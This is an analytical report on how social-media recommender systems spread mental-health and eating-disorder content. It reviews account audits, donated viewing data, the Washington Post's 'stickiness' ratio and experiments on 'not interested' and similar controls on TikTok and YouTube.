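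That would fit the finding that distress and help searches led to the same amount of mental-health content. It would also mean that the system might not respond much to a sad person who lingers on anything sad, but would respond to one who lingers on a single subject, as Ines does by stopping only at videos about bodies. But the evidence is thin. Le and colleagues used one account for each kind of video and compared them all with the same unpersonalised feed, which could by chance have been unusually sad or cheerful. Their accounts also pressed "like", which Ines does not do. And an account that looked for sad videos about cats received about 2.2 times as many sad videos overall, so tone may matter once the system has a topic to attach it to.

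### An account without moods

Simulated accounts can test only the recommendation link. An engaged account was scripted to spend an extra 25 seconds on each mental-health video, on the seventh day as on the first. It had not become sadder, and it could not choose to watch for longer or stop. In the terms of the small model, the test measures part of k and provides no information about b, the effect of the feed on distress.

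The missing reactions could make the scripts either too mild or too extreme. Winstone and colleagues interviewed British teenagers and used "Scroll more when depressed" as one of the labels for their answers. A person who reacts that way would watch more of the feed as her mood fell, giving TikTok more to learn from, whereas the engaged accounts always stopped after 40 videos. But a depressed person also watches videos about football and cookery, and TikTok learns from that viewing too.

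The avoidant script is also unrealistic. It skipped mental-health videos and showed strong interest in everything else. A person who hurries past upsetting videos but finds little else to enjoy would give TikTok much less to replace them with. The script also always managed to move on from mental-health videos. In *'Falling down the rabbit hole'*, young people with experience of eating disorders described a strong impulse to watch such videos even when they expected them to be unhelpful. "You know you shouldn't, but you do," one participant said.

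### From recovery posts to harmful ones

People recovering from an eating disorder have good reasons to look for others who have been through the same thing. A recommender system may respond to that interest by showing them material that promotes the illness. Griffiths and colleagues call this "algorithmic linkage". If many people who watch recovery videos also stop at videos of extremely thin bodies, the system may recommend videos of thin bodies to a new user who has watched only recovery videos.

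Golbeck (2025), in *Recommender System-Induced Eating Disorder Relapse*, tested for this on Pinterest. Griffiths and colleagues report that she examined the content of posts and queried the platform to see what it recommended. After users viewed posts about recovery, Pinterest recommended posts that reinforced eating disorders. This is more direct evidence than the TikTok test that looking for help can lead to harmful content, because the harmful recommendations followed engagement with recovery content itself. However, a change in what Pinterest recommends would not by itself show that anyone relapsed.

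An earlier and less formal look at Pinterest, in *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media*, found a similar mixture from the opposite starting point. It began with a post carrying the slogan "nothing tastes as good as skinny feels". Pinterest apparently treated healthy and harmful content as one subject, recommending tips for getting healthy and advice on spotting the signs of anorexia next to posts that urged people not to eat.

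For *Blurring the Boundaries*, Griffiths and colleagues collected 250 TikTok posts in June 2025, taking the first 25 search results for each of ten popular recovery hashtags. They found clear encouragement to recover in 58% of the posts, but 50% contained something that could reinforce an eating disorder, such as calorie counts, before-and-after pictures or romanticized accounts of starvation. Some posts contained both. One creator wrote about an "ed to gym pipeline", apparently replacing one compulsion with another.

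The figure of 50% depends on the researchers' judgement. One researcher led the coding and discussed it with a colleague, using a method meant more for interpreting posts than for counting them. Where they saw a risk in an honest account of a bad day in hospital, someone else might see support. They also took the posts from search results without logging in, so the proportion in a patient's own feed could be higher or lower.

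The feeds of the 42 patients in the Melbourne data offer some evidence on that. In one month, the patients received an average of 139 videos with recovery hashtags, more than three times the number with hashtags promoting eating disorders. Patients who received more of one kind also tended to receive more of the other. The correlation was 0.91, or 0.81 after the researchers adjusted for each patient's total number of videos. They excluded videos with both kinds of hashtag, so double counting does not explain the correlation.

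Correlations this high could arise if TikTok treated recovery and illness as related topics, or if some patients were deeply absorbed in eating disorders and watched both kinds of video while others had little interest in either. The researchers did not examine which kind of video appeared first. They recommend testing the first explanation with simulated accounts that engage with recovery videos, in a test like Golbeck's on Pinterest. Jamie and colleagues ran a similar test, but its searches were about depression, and its engaged accounts lingered on every mental-health video, harmful or not. It therefore cannot show what happens to somebody who watches only the helpful ones.

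Patients who received more recovery videos had neither milder nor more severe symptoms, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

### What people in recovery describe

Interviews can help explain why people watch and how they feel afterwards, which tests with simulated accounts do not. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* summarises a study in which Paula Saukko and colleagues interviewed 31 British adults with current or past eating disorders. Many had gone to TikTok or Instagram for content about recovery and mental wellbeing. They described being drawn into repeated videos about weight loss and beauty, which intensified their guilt and their comparisons with other people. One said that after watching someone's weight-loss story, "you move on to the next video and it's the same again".

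Some of them also felt bombarded with advertisements for diets and fitness products after engaging with material about eating disorders. Tests with simulated accounts can easily miss these advertisements. Le and colleagues, for instance, had their accounts skip every advertisement to avoid interfering with TikTok's advertising business.

The same people also described benefits. Many used the platforms to find practical advice on recovery, messages about self-compassion and posts that encouraged acceptance of all bodies. One described supportive posts as "that little boost that everything's ok". Others saved messages or pictures to look at in difficult moments. But seeing other people's recoveries occasionally led some to compare themselves unfavourably. Participants also tried to control what they saw by blocking upsetting content, unfollowing accounts and reporting advertisements.

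*Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing* (Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly mixed accounts from teenagers. They said that mental-health content could make them feel less alone and give them ideas for coping, but could also overwhelm them or set off rumination. The effect depended on their mood at the time, how far they had recovered and how often they saw such content. If that is right, any study that labels videos simply as supportive or harmful misses these differences. In the small model, b could be negative for a recovery video on a good day and positive on a bad one.

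People may also keep returning to content because they expect it to help. In *Feeding the Crave*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2023) studied people with eating disorders in two rounds, with 23 participants in the first and 22 in the second. The participants watched videos of cooking and eating, hoping this would help them overcome their condition, but Choi and colleagues describe them as trapped in a cycle of such videos. Like Ines with her exercise videos, someone with anorexia may keep watching in the hope that the next video of a person eating will make eating easier.

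In a survey by the eating-disorder charity Beat, several respondents described avoiding online platforms or deleting their accounts because they found the platforms harmful. One stayed off certain sites during recovery and said this helped build self-esteem. Another said it had been easier to stop when people had to search for such material, rather than receiving it through recommendations.

These accounts show that people experience something like the suspected loop, but not how common it is. *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, for example, draws on 17 of its researchers' 30 interviews, chosen because the participants had talked about how TikTok affected them. Saukko, in *How social media draws vulnerable users back to eating disorder content*, writes that her research does not show that social media causes eating disorders or that particular content leads to relapse.

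### Why the tests are hard to repeat

Journalists and campaign groups had used simulated accounts for several years before the help-seeking test. According to Xue and colleagues, the *Wall Street Journal* ran more than 100 automated accounts on TikTok in 2021 and found that watching time was central to what TikTok showed them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported at the end of 2022 that TikTok had recommended content about suicide, eating disorders and mental health to accounts created for adolescents. Amnesty International published its own tests in 2023. The Center's *YouTube’s Anorexia Algorithm* (2024) classified one in three of 1,000 YouTube recommendations for teenage girls as eating-disorder content.

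*TikTok threw my account down a pro-eating disorder rabbit hole* (Little, 2026) describes a test with a single account run for the campaign group Media Matters. A test this small is enough to show that TikTok can recommend pro-eating disorder material, but not how often it does, and TikTok may change the system before anyone else repeats the test.

Researchers in Slovakia set out to repeat earlier studies of what shapes TikTok's For You feed, mainly one from 2022 and one from 2024 (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*). The work took five months and about nine person-months of effort. They ran pairs of accounts that differed in one respect, such as location, watching time or whether the account liked certain videos. Each account went through 250 videos on each of four visits, about a day apart, in January and February 2025.

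The earlier studies found that following a creator changed the feed most, and that watching time had about as much influence as liking. In 2025, watching time appeared to have the strongest influence. The earlier studies also found little extra effect from watching more than 75% of a video, but Mosnar and colleagues found a strong effect when accounts watched videos for four times their length. Feeds also differed more in 2025, when two accounts that behaved identically shared about 10% of their content, compared with about 35% in the 2022 study.

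It is hard to say why. TikTok may have changed its ranking, the supply of videos may have changed, or the earlier researchers may have made mistakes. In some of the original tests, accounts had spent less time on the videos they were supposed to like than on other videos. Mosnar and colleagues could not redo the original calculations because the earlier teams had not released the videos their accounts received. One team's published code lacked essential parts, and the link to the other team's code no longer worked.

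TikTok had also become harder to study. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in twenty a live broadcast, and changes to the website kept breaking the software that controlled the accounts. TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the tests and another 15 afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to give up testing there. They suspect some accounts attracted attention because their internet connections were not in the countries the supplier had promised.

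The team's own main result also needs caution. The records they requested from TikTok contained almost complete viewing histories but were missing most of the accounts' likes and follows. The recommender may therefore never have received those likes and follows, which would exaggerate the influence of watching relative to liking and following. The result also depended on the measure. Watching a random selection of videos for longer made the hashtags in an account's feed diverge slightly from those in its partner's, which suggests that the feed was adapting. But the team also expected a personalised feed to contain less popular videos, and by that measure the partner's feed had adapted more.

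Some results were stable. When the researchers repeated some tests within a short period, they found no significant differences. When accounts watched videos on chosen subjects for longer, the share of such videos in their feeds rose steadily. The *Wall Street Journal*'s accounts and those of Jamie and colleagues responded in the same direction. We can therefore reasonably expect that lingering on a subject will bring more of it, but not that the subject will always make up 45% of what someone watches.

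Nobody can repeat the help-seeking test exactly because Jamie and colleagues chose not to release their scripts, videos or data, partly to prevent others from using them to find harmful material. That concern is reasonable, but it leaves later researchers with the same difficulty that Mosnar and colleagues faced. The test also covered only one week at the start of January, when self-improvement videos are probably more common than usual. Its fixed 25 extra seconds could amount to several viewings of a short clip or a small part of a long one, which may matter if TikTok responds to the proportion of a video a user watches.

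Mosnar and colleagues recommend running the same tests continuously, on several platforms, with accounts that behave more like people. For example, an account can replay a real person's viewing history, as researchers have done on YouTube. Researchers can also study those histories directly, without simulated accounts, and see how a feed changes over months instead of a week.

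## How long mental-health videos stay in real TikTok feeds

In 2025 The Washington Post analysed TikTok viewing histories donated by its readers. Its article on mental health, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?*, used the records of nearly 900 people in the United States. The journalists concluded that mental-health videos are "stickier" than many others, because watching one brings more of them and users have to skip more videos to clear them from their feeds. The analysis reflects how real people use TikTok, which simulated accounts may not. But the Post's measure of stickiness may mostly reflect how often people skip mental-health videos, rather than how TikTok responds when they do.

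### From an archive to a topic

Like the Melbourne volunteers, the Post's readers requested their records from TikTok, then submitted them through an online form. Brezel explains in *MCP Census*, a page of engineering projects, that software scanned each file for malware before reporters could use it, and that the team tried to collect only the information they needed.

These records do not show how long a person watched each video or whether they pressed "not interested" (iPhone in Canada, *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing*, 2025). *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2024) estimated watching time from the gaps between videos and treated any gap longer than 105 seconds as a break. The Post presumably did something similar, since its analysis depends on whether people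 finished each video.

The Post downloaded the 14.8 million videos its volunteers had received and sorted them into topics by searching for keywords in the transcripts and on-screen text. This can find videos without a relevant hashtag, which the Melbourne study would have missed. But keywords are a poor guide to tone, and the mental-health topic includes jokes and useful advice. It also covers autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), as well as depression and anxiety.

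The Post's articles cover different numbers of users. GIJN's *What’s Next for a Devastated Gaza, TikTok’s Addictive Algorithm* reports that an earlier article, on how much time people spend on TikTok, used records from 1 April to 5 September 2024 for more than 1,100 people, 800 of them in the United States. Leaving out users in other countries explains most of the drop to "nearly 900" in the later article, but not why that article includes more Americans. The earlier analysis grouped people by how much they used TikTok in the first week of April, so it may have excluded Americans whose records began later.

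### Fifty videos before and fifty after

For each video on a topic, the Post compared the 50 videos the user had received before it with the 50 that followed:

change = videos on the topic in the next 50 − videos on the topic in the previous 50

The journalists averaged these changes separately for videos that users watched at least 90% of and for videos they skipped. Dividing the average rise after a watched video by the average fall after a skipped one gives the number of skips needed to undo one full viewing. That number was 2.2 for mental health and 1.3 for cats or politics. Skincare also persisted more than politics or Taylor Swift, according to InsideHook's *Why Do Some TikTok Topics Linger Longer Than Others?*.

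Suppose Ines watches ten videos about anxiety to the end. By the Post's figures, she would have to skip 22 more to return her feed to its earlier state, compared with 13 if the videos had been about cats. The article does not give the average effects of a full viewing and a skip separately, so we can't tell how much her feed would change in the meantime. If each full viewing added 0.22 videos to the next 50 and each skip removed 0.1, ten viewings would add about two videos. If the averages were 1.1 and 0.5, which also work out to 2.2 skips per viewing, ten viewings would add 11.

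### What the ratio counts

The ratio also has an arithmetical problem. If three mental-health videos appear close together in Ines's feed, with no others nearby, the first has two after it and none before it, so its change is +2. The second has one on each side, so its change is 0, and the third has a change of −2. These changes add up to zero, as they would for any number of videos in any order, because each pair of nearby videos adds one to the earlier video's change and subtracts one from the later video's.

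The total rise after watched videos must therefore equal the total fall after skipped ones:

number watched × average rise = number skipped × average fall

average rise ÷ average fall = number skipped ÷ number watched

If Ines watches the first of her three videos and skips the other two, the average rise is 2 and the average fall is 1. The ratio is 2, which is just the number of videos she skipped for each one she watched.

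The Post's description of its method suggests that it counted each video as either watched or skipped and pooled all users' videos before averaging. If so, the figure of 2.2 means that people skipped 2.2 mental-health videos for every one they watched. They would then have watched about 31% of mental-health videos, compared with about 43% of videos about cats or politics. Those percentages would give the same ratios however strongly TikTok responded to each skip.

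Zannettou and colleagues found that people watched 45% of all videos to the end. That is about 1.2 skipped videos for each one finished, close to the Post's ratio of 1.3 for cats and politics. The match is suggestive but not conclusive, because the Post may have left out partly watched videos or given each user equal weight.

People might finish fewer mental-health videos because these tend to be longer, since it takes time to describe something like a childhood trauma. Or they might want such videos only some of the time. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who worked with the Post on related research, suggested the second explanation for why the topic stays in feeds.

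The separate averages would be more informative. A large rise after watched videos would mean that people tend to watch the early videos in a run on one topic and skip the later ones. TikTok could cause this pattern by responding to what people watch, but it could also occur if people lost interest partway through a run that was going to end anyway, for instance because a trend had passed.

TikTok spokesperson Mahsau Cullinane called the Post's methodology incomplete and said it did not "reflect the reality of how our recommendation system works". Cullinane also said the company was "transparent" about how the feed works. TikTok describes in general terms some of the data its algorithm uses but gives few details, so outsiders cannot check how heavily the algorithm weighs a skip.

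### Why the videos might keep coming

Mental-health videos may still be hard to get rid of, even if the ratio is a poor measure. Amy Russell, 35, told the Post that scrolling past ADHD videos did not seem to reduce them. About one in 11 videos in her feed was about mental health. Her experience is consistent with the test by Jamie and colleagues, in which scripted avoidance reduced mental-health videos but did not eliminate them.

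One possible reason is that there are so many of these videos. About as many TikTok posts use #mentalhealth as #sports. If TikTok regularly adds popular videos to everyone's feed, some will be about mental health no matter how many a user skips. Users may also cause TikTok to show them more of these videos without realising it. The Post found that watching videos about romantic relationships made users more likely to receive mental-health content. That could be because TikTok links the two subjects, or because of the keywords, since people discussing a break-up may well mention anxiety or therapy.

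Stevie Chancellor, who studies AI at the University of Minnesota, suggested that the reason could be commercial, because people who see many mental-health videos may stay on TikTok longer or spend more money later. Chancellor also thought the effect might be entirely unintentional. The Post's analysis does not test either idea.

Mental-health videos that stay in a feed don't necessarily harm the viewer. Russell's early videos led her to seek an assessment, and she says the resulting diagnosis and medication changed her life for the better. But a 2022 study of 100 popular TikTok videos about ADHD classed 52% as misleading, 27% as personal experience and 21% as useful. Kailey Stephen-Lane, 30, temporarily stopped using TikTok because videos about the symptoms of obsessive compulsive disorder were making her own symptoms worse. The break also interrupted any feedback loop, since TikTok had no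 new data on what she watched.

The Post's volunteers may not be typical, since people who request their TikTok archive and send it to a newspaper are probably more curious or worried about their feeds than most users. The analysis also has no measure of mood, so it cannot show whether mental-health videos persisted more in distressed users' feeds.

### More videos, but no more of them finished

Zannettou and colleagues tested whether TikTok users skip less over time, as they should if the app gets better at predicting what they want to watch. The study used 9.2 million video views from 347 users, recorded between July 2020 and February 2022. On average, participants watched 107 videos on their first day and more than 200 a day after 80 days of use. Their daily viewing time rose from 29 minutes to more than 50 after 120 days. The share of videos they watched to the end stayed at about 45%,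 but they liked more of what they saw, and the share of likes for videos from accounts they didn't follow rose from 6% to 12%.

Zannettou and colleagues offer two explanations for the flat completion rate. Predicting what someone will finish may be too difficult, or TikTok may deliberately mix in videos people will skip, to keep them scrolling for the next good one. They also acknowledge that the rate may be flat because people with limited time become choosier.

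Watching more videos can increase a person's exposure to mental-health content even if the mix stays the same. At Russell's rate of one in 11, someone who watches 107 videos a day sees about ten on mental health, and someone who watches 200 sees about 18.

The growth in viewing is probably an overestimate for TikTok users as a whole. The researchers accepted only records covering at least three months, which excluded anyone who tried TikTok and soon gave it up. They also counted only days when a person used the app. The pattern still held when they restricted the analysis to people active for all 120 days.

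The Post's earlier article reported a similar rise. Among the fifth of users who watched least in the first week of April 2024, daily viewing went from 30 to 70 minutes over five months. Some of that increase was to be expected, because a group chosen for its low viewing in one week will include people who were busy that week and will tend to watch more later.

Paying people for their data also creates problems. Zannettou and colleagues offered between $5 and $20 and aimed their advertisements at Americans, but 52% of participants were from Africa. They also rejected 31 duplicate or nearly duplicate files from people trying to get paid more than once. TikTok's records were incomplete too, with no likes for any participant for two months.

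### How much of a feed is personal

In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used the same donated files to estimate how much of a feed TikTok tailors to the user. They took the first 1,000 videos, or roughly ten days of viewing, from each of 220 people. They counted a video as personalised if it was connected to something the person had seen or done before. For example, it could share a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the person had liked or watched to the end, or come from the same creator as any of those 50.

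By this test, a little over half the videos were personalised, but unrelated videos can share a hashtag by chance. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers shuffled videos between users, so that each feed became a mixture of other people's. About 20% of the videos in the shuffled feeds still counted as personalised. So did 31% of the videos shown to five automated accounts that watched, skipped or liked videos at random or by a fixed rule. Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that TikTok draws on users' interests to choose between 30% and 50% of videos. They got the lower figure by subtracting the 20% found in shuffled feeds.

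That subtraction removes slightly too much, because chance matches matter only among videos that TikTok did not personalise. If p is the personalised share and the test catches every such video, then:

p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.5

This gives p = 0.375, or about 38%. The true share could be higher, since TikTok can match videos to people in ways that don't show up in hashtags or creators. It could also be lower, because shuffling mixed videos from users in different countries. The real feeds may have looked more personal partly because each person received videos popular in their own country.

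The researchers also compared the users with the most and least personalised feeds. The most personalised group liked 14% of their videos and received 30% from accounts they followed, compared with 3% and 2% for the least personalised group. The groups differed less in how much of each video they watched, averaging 93% and 84%. Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that likes and follows drive personalisation most. But their test uses likes and follows to decide which videos are personalised, so people who like and follow more will tend to get higher personalisation scores even if TikTok ignores both.

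The first 1,000 videos may also differ from later ones. Mosnar and colleagues found signs that TikTok responds to likes by showing a wider range of topics at first, and concentrates on known interests only after about 1,000 videos. In any case, an average across all topics cannot show how many of Russell's ADHD videos TikTok would have recommended without her viewing history.

### Adding mood to the record

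The closest 2026 study recorded people's phone screens rather than tracking their TikTok accounts. For *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms*, Kelly, Chi and colleagues (2026) took a screenshot every five seconds from the phones of 145 adults for a year, collecting 111 million images. Participants also completed a survey about anxiety and depression every two weeks, for an average of 24 surveys each.

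Day-to-day changes in the emotional tone of what a person saw on their screen predicted later changes in that person's symptoms. More exposure to subdued negative material, closer to sadness than alarm, was associated with higher anxiety and depression. Differences between people's screens did not predict changes in their symptoms, which is a reason to follow individuals over time rather than compare groups' average feeds.

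The study also ran much longer than the experiments on mood and browsing, which measured effects over minutes. But the screenshots captured everything on the phone, so a sad message from a friend could count as much as a recommended video. And the researchers did not change what anyone saw, so they could not rule out an outside cause.

Other researchers are linking mood to records from TikTok itself. *The Association Between TikTok and Mental Health*, a paper by Cork, Piwek and colleagues that is still under review, compares second-by-second activity on the app with users' well-being. The researchers conclude that what people see matters more than what they do. Amy Orben's team at the University of Cambridge recruited about 500 pupils aged 13 to 18 to donate their TikTok and Instagram data, so it could look for links between content and mood (University of Cambridge, 2025).

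Orben has since collected TikTok archives from more than 10,000 young people in Britain. Georgia Tech's *New Study Could Show How TikTok’s Algorithm Affects Youth Mental Health* (2026) announces a four-year study based on these archives. The team, which includes Homa Hosseinmardi from the help-seeking test, also plans to simulate feeds with AI and see how viewers might reach harmful material.

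## What happens when users say they are not interested

If pressing "not interested" reliably removed a subject, Ines could stop the recommendations herself, however long she had lingered on videos of flat stomachs before. Experiments on YouTube and TikTok have found that such controls reduce unwanted videos. The reduction was modest for real people on YouTube and much larger for scripted accounts that kept pressing the button and watched nothing similar afterwards.

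### From a button to a ranking

A platform can treat negative feedback as a filter. Once a user blocks a channel, the software stops considering that channel's videos for recommendation, however high they score. But if the user blocks one fitness creator, the software can still recommend videos from hundreds of others.

Feedback can change the predictions that go into a post's score. Social Media Today gives X's 2026 weights as −43 for "not interested", −31 for a block, −59 for a mute and −234 for a report. Raising a post's predicted chance of drawing a "not interested" from 1% to 10% therefore increases its penalty from 0.43 points to 4.3. Pressing the button affects other posts only if it raises this predicted chance for them. Even then, a post can stay near the top if X also predicts that the user will like it and spend a long time looking at it.

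The press may also have no influence on which candidates the system gathers. Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, explain that models for this step mainly learn to predict positive responses, and often leave dislikes to later stages. The team, mostly Google engineers, retrained one such model to minimise:

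loss = −Σ r · log(p) − Σ w · log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the model recommends an item. The first sum covers items that users responded to well, and the second covers items they rejected, with r and w as weights. Training therefore raises p for the well-received items and lowers it for the rejected ones.

Wang and colleagues simulated users who watched an item for a long time and then either disliked it or did not. When the model only received dislikes as part of the user's history, a dislike cut similar recommendations by about 23%. When the model was also trained on dislikes, the cut was about 61%. The same press can thus have very different effects, depending on engineering decisions that users cannot see. The change was much smaller among real users of a short-form content platform, who pressed "dislike" on the homepage 2.4% less often.

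### Mozilla's "Stop Recommending" button

In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested four YouTube controls for Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The extension randomly assigned each person's button to send YouTube a "dislike", a "not interested" or a "don't recommend channel", or to remove the video from their watch history. In a control group, the button sent nothing, which let the researchers measure how often videos similar to the rejected ones came back without feedback. A sixth group saw no button.

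Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covers 22,722 people who took part between December 2021 and June 2022, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video. The researchers paired each rejected video with the recommendations that followed. Research assistants judged about 44,000 pairs and called a recommendation bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. One bad pair was a list of the scariest horror-film endings and a list of the scariest openings. A model trained on these judgements estimated the similarity of the rest of the 163 million pairs.

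Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports that blocking the channel prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removing the video from the history 29%, disliking it 12% and pressing "not interested" 11%. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* used a model to estimate that about 2.3% of the control group's recommendations were bad. If those percentages applied to ordinary feeds, blocking the channel would reduce bad recommendations from 23 in every thousand to 13, and pressing "not interested" would reduce them to about 20.

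The percentages come from the pairs that assistants judged, most of which the team had selected to include many likely matches. Bad recommendations therefore made up 22% of the judged pairs, almost ten times their share in ordinary feeds. This can make a control look weaker than it is. Suppose a control halved the number of bad recommendations, from 23 to 11.5 per thousand. If the assistants saw every bad recommendation but only one in 12 of the others, they would measure a fall of 44% instead of 50%. A distortion of that size is too small to explain the weak result for "not interested".

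YouTube objected to Mozilla's standard, saying that the controls act on a particular video or channel and do not block a whole topic, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*. That is a fair point about what Mozilla measured, though someone who rejects one gruesome video probably does not want another from a different channel. The channel block also did less than YouTube described. The rejected channel supplied about 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group and 0.1% after people had blocked it. Some of them may have returned to the channel through a search, but Mozilla doubts this explains every case.

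In Mozilla's *‘Nothing changed’*, a survey with 2,757 responses, 39% of those who had used the controls noticed no change in their recommendations. Others said that unwanted videos disappeared and then gradually returned. However, the experiment found no significant change in the controls' effect after more than four weeks. The survey respondents had chosen to install a tool for reporting regrettable recommendations, so they were probably more dissatisfied than most users.

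### The same controls with scripted users

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, obtained much better results with simulated accounts. Each of 139 accounts watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right. Each account then used one method 40 times to try to remove the topic from its recommendations. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and beside a video on the topic, before and after these attempts.

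| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in topic's share of homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike a video already watched | 12% for all dislikes | 45% |
| Dislike a recommended video | 12% for all dislikes | 30% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The scripts' persistence probably explains part of the gap. They looked 40 times within a few hours for something to reject, whereas Mozilla's volunteers rejected an average of five videos each over as much as seven months. The scripts that pressed "not interested" also watched nothing on the topic afterwards. A volunteer could reject one horror video and watch another the next evening, which could lead YouTube to recommend more. People in Mozilla's control group could also still use YouTube's own buttons, and any use of them would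 narrow the difference between the groups.

The two studies also measured different things. Liu and colleagues counted every video from channels on a broad topic, which had filled about 20–40% of the homepage before the controls were used. Mozilla checked recommendations of every kind for resemblance to one rejected video. The 88% applies only to the homepage. None of the controls made a significant difference to the recommendations beside a playing video on the topic, perhaps because YouTube chooses those largely to match the video. Mozilla included both places in its overall figures and found the controls slightly less effective beside videos.

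These differences do not fully explain why "not interested" came first in one study and last in the other. In the simulated accounts, blocking a channel mostly allowed other channels on the same topic to appear. But in Mozilla's experiment, blocking a channel was the most effective control even against similar videos from other channels. The exact ranking of the controls in the simulated test may not be reliable, since each combination of topic and control had only five accounts and 50 homepage recommendations.

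### "Not interested" on TikTok in 2026

Levi Kaplan, a doctoral student at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News (2026) that his team wanted to investigate users' complaints that TikTok's "not interested" button did not remember their preferences. For *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the team ran accounts on the mobile app, which most people use, rather than the website. They also found a way to copy an account's viewing history to new accounts, so several accounts could start with the same history and respond differently to TikTok's recommendations.

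The researchers first trained each account on cooking, fitness or sports betting. The account watched 25 search results, then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed and watched only those on its topic. Fitness videos made up 38% of the feed for accounts trained on fitness, compared with 1.5% for an account that skipped everything.

In a preliminary test on cooking, copied accounts went through another 200 videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that pressed "not interested". The 4.75% was not significantly different from the share for accounts with no interest in cooking. The accounts that pressed "not interested" had watched each cooking video first, so the button outweighed the viewing time. In the main experiment, which had five runs for each topic, pressing "not interested" reduced the topic significantly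 more than skipping did in ten of the 15 runs.

Kaplan and colleagues then had some accounts start watching the topic again. They counted a "relapse" if, over the next 200 videos, an account that had resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than an account that kept rejecting it. This happened in 11 of 15 runs when the accounts had rejected the topic by skipping videos, and in five of 15 when they had used "not interested". Two of those five were on fitness. A relapse is not necessarily a fault, because a person who starts watching fitness videos again may want them. The system cannot distinguish her from Ines, who rejects them on good days and watches them again on bad days.

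The ten runs without a relapse do not show that the button has a lasting effect. Each comparison involved only two accounts, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. An account that received few videos on the topic also had few chances to show renewed interest. The patients in the Melbourne study watched about 200 videos a day, so a test of that length is too short to show much about what happens after a month.

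The scripts rejected every video the software identified as on-topic, which few users would do, and simulated no new interest to replace the old one. Kaplan and colleagues say the button could have a measurable effect and still disappoint the people who use it.

### Starting the feed again

TikTok also lets users refresh the For You feed and filter out keywords, but Kaplan and colleagues did not test either option. The closest evidence in this report on the effect of a reset comes from the YouTube accounts that deleted videos from their histories. They had watched 40 videos and made 40 deletions, which erased almost all of YouTube's record of their viewing. Alt-right and political left videos disappeared from their homepages, and political right videos fell from 24% to 4%. Antitheist videos fell only from 32% to 24%, which was not a statistically significant change.

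A reset may clear the feed completely and still not break the loop. In the small model, with b at 0.5 and k at 1, the remark in the changing room leaves Ines with a distress of 16 and a feed with 18% dieting videos. Clearing the feed once changes neither b nor k, so her distress and the share of dieting videos eventually return to those values. A control that permanently halved k would lower her distress to about 11 and the share of dieting videos to about 7%. A reset would have a lasting effect only if the break from the videos changed something else, such as her habit of stopping to compare herself with the women in them.

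### Ineffective and backfiring feedback

An ineffective control leaves a user with roughly the feed she would have had anyway, while one that backfires brings her more of the unwanted material than if she had done nothing. The two are easy to confuse because a feed can get worse after a complaint for unrelated reasons. When the YouTube accounts disliked recommended videos from the political right, the topic's share of their homepages rose from 26% to 34%. The share rose by almost exactly the same proportion, from 32% to 42%, among accounts that only refreshed the page, so the increase isn't evidence that disliking backfired.

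One respondent to Mozilla's survey felt "punished" for trying to change the recommendations. But in Mozilla's experiment, all four controls reduced bad recommendations on average. Liu and colleagues found that no control significantly increased unwanted recommendations, and Kaplan and colleagues found that "not interested" reduced recommendations on the rejected topic. Averages can hide exceptions, but none of these experiments supports the belief that pressing the buttons leads to more unwanted recommendations.

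Individual cases cannot show whether buttons for limiting unwanted content work, even when the user's distress is real. Panoptykon Foundation's *Martwisz się o zdrowie?* (2023) describes a woman in Poland who complained of seeing many toxic posts on Facebook. In less than two months, the site showed her more than 2,500 posts labelled as suggested for her. The foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, concluded that Facebook exploits users' fears and that its buttons do not work. Without a similar feed in which nobody pressed the buttons, one cannot tell whether they reduced unwanted content slightly, had no effect or increased it.

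Angry comments are a more plausible way for feedback to backfire, because a ranking system may count them as engagement. According to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, a file published with Twitter's code in 2023 valued a reply at 27 retweets, or 54 likes. Unless another part of the system took account of tone, an angry reply would count as much as a friendly one. Neither the YouTube experiments nor the TikTok test measured the effect of comments, so they do not show whether this happens in practice.

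### Who presses the button

Many people do not know about the controls that could help them. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who had used YouTube and weighted the answers to match the age and gender of YouTube's adult users. About 44% did not know that "not interested" existed, and 65% did not know about "don't recommend channel". Almost everyone knew about "dislike". Among people who knew about "not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to remove them. The survey did not include teenagers.

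Both YouTube and TikTok make users open a menu or press and hold to find "not interested". Mozilla's one-click button appeared to more than double feedback, from 37 to 80 responses per thousand videos watched, but the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded people who gave feedback more than 50 times. People who saw the button did not watch fewer videos, so making feedback easier does not necessarily reduce viewing.

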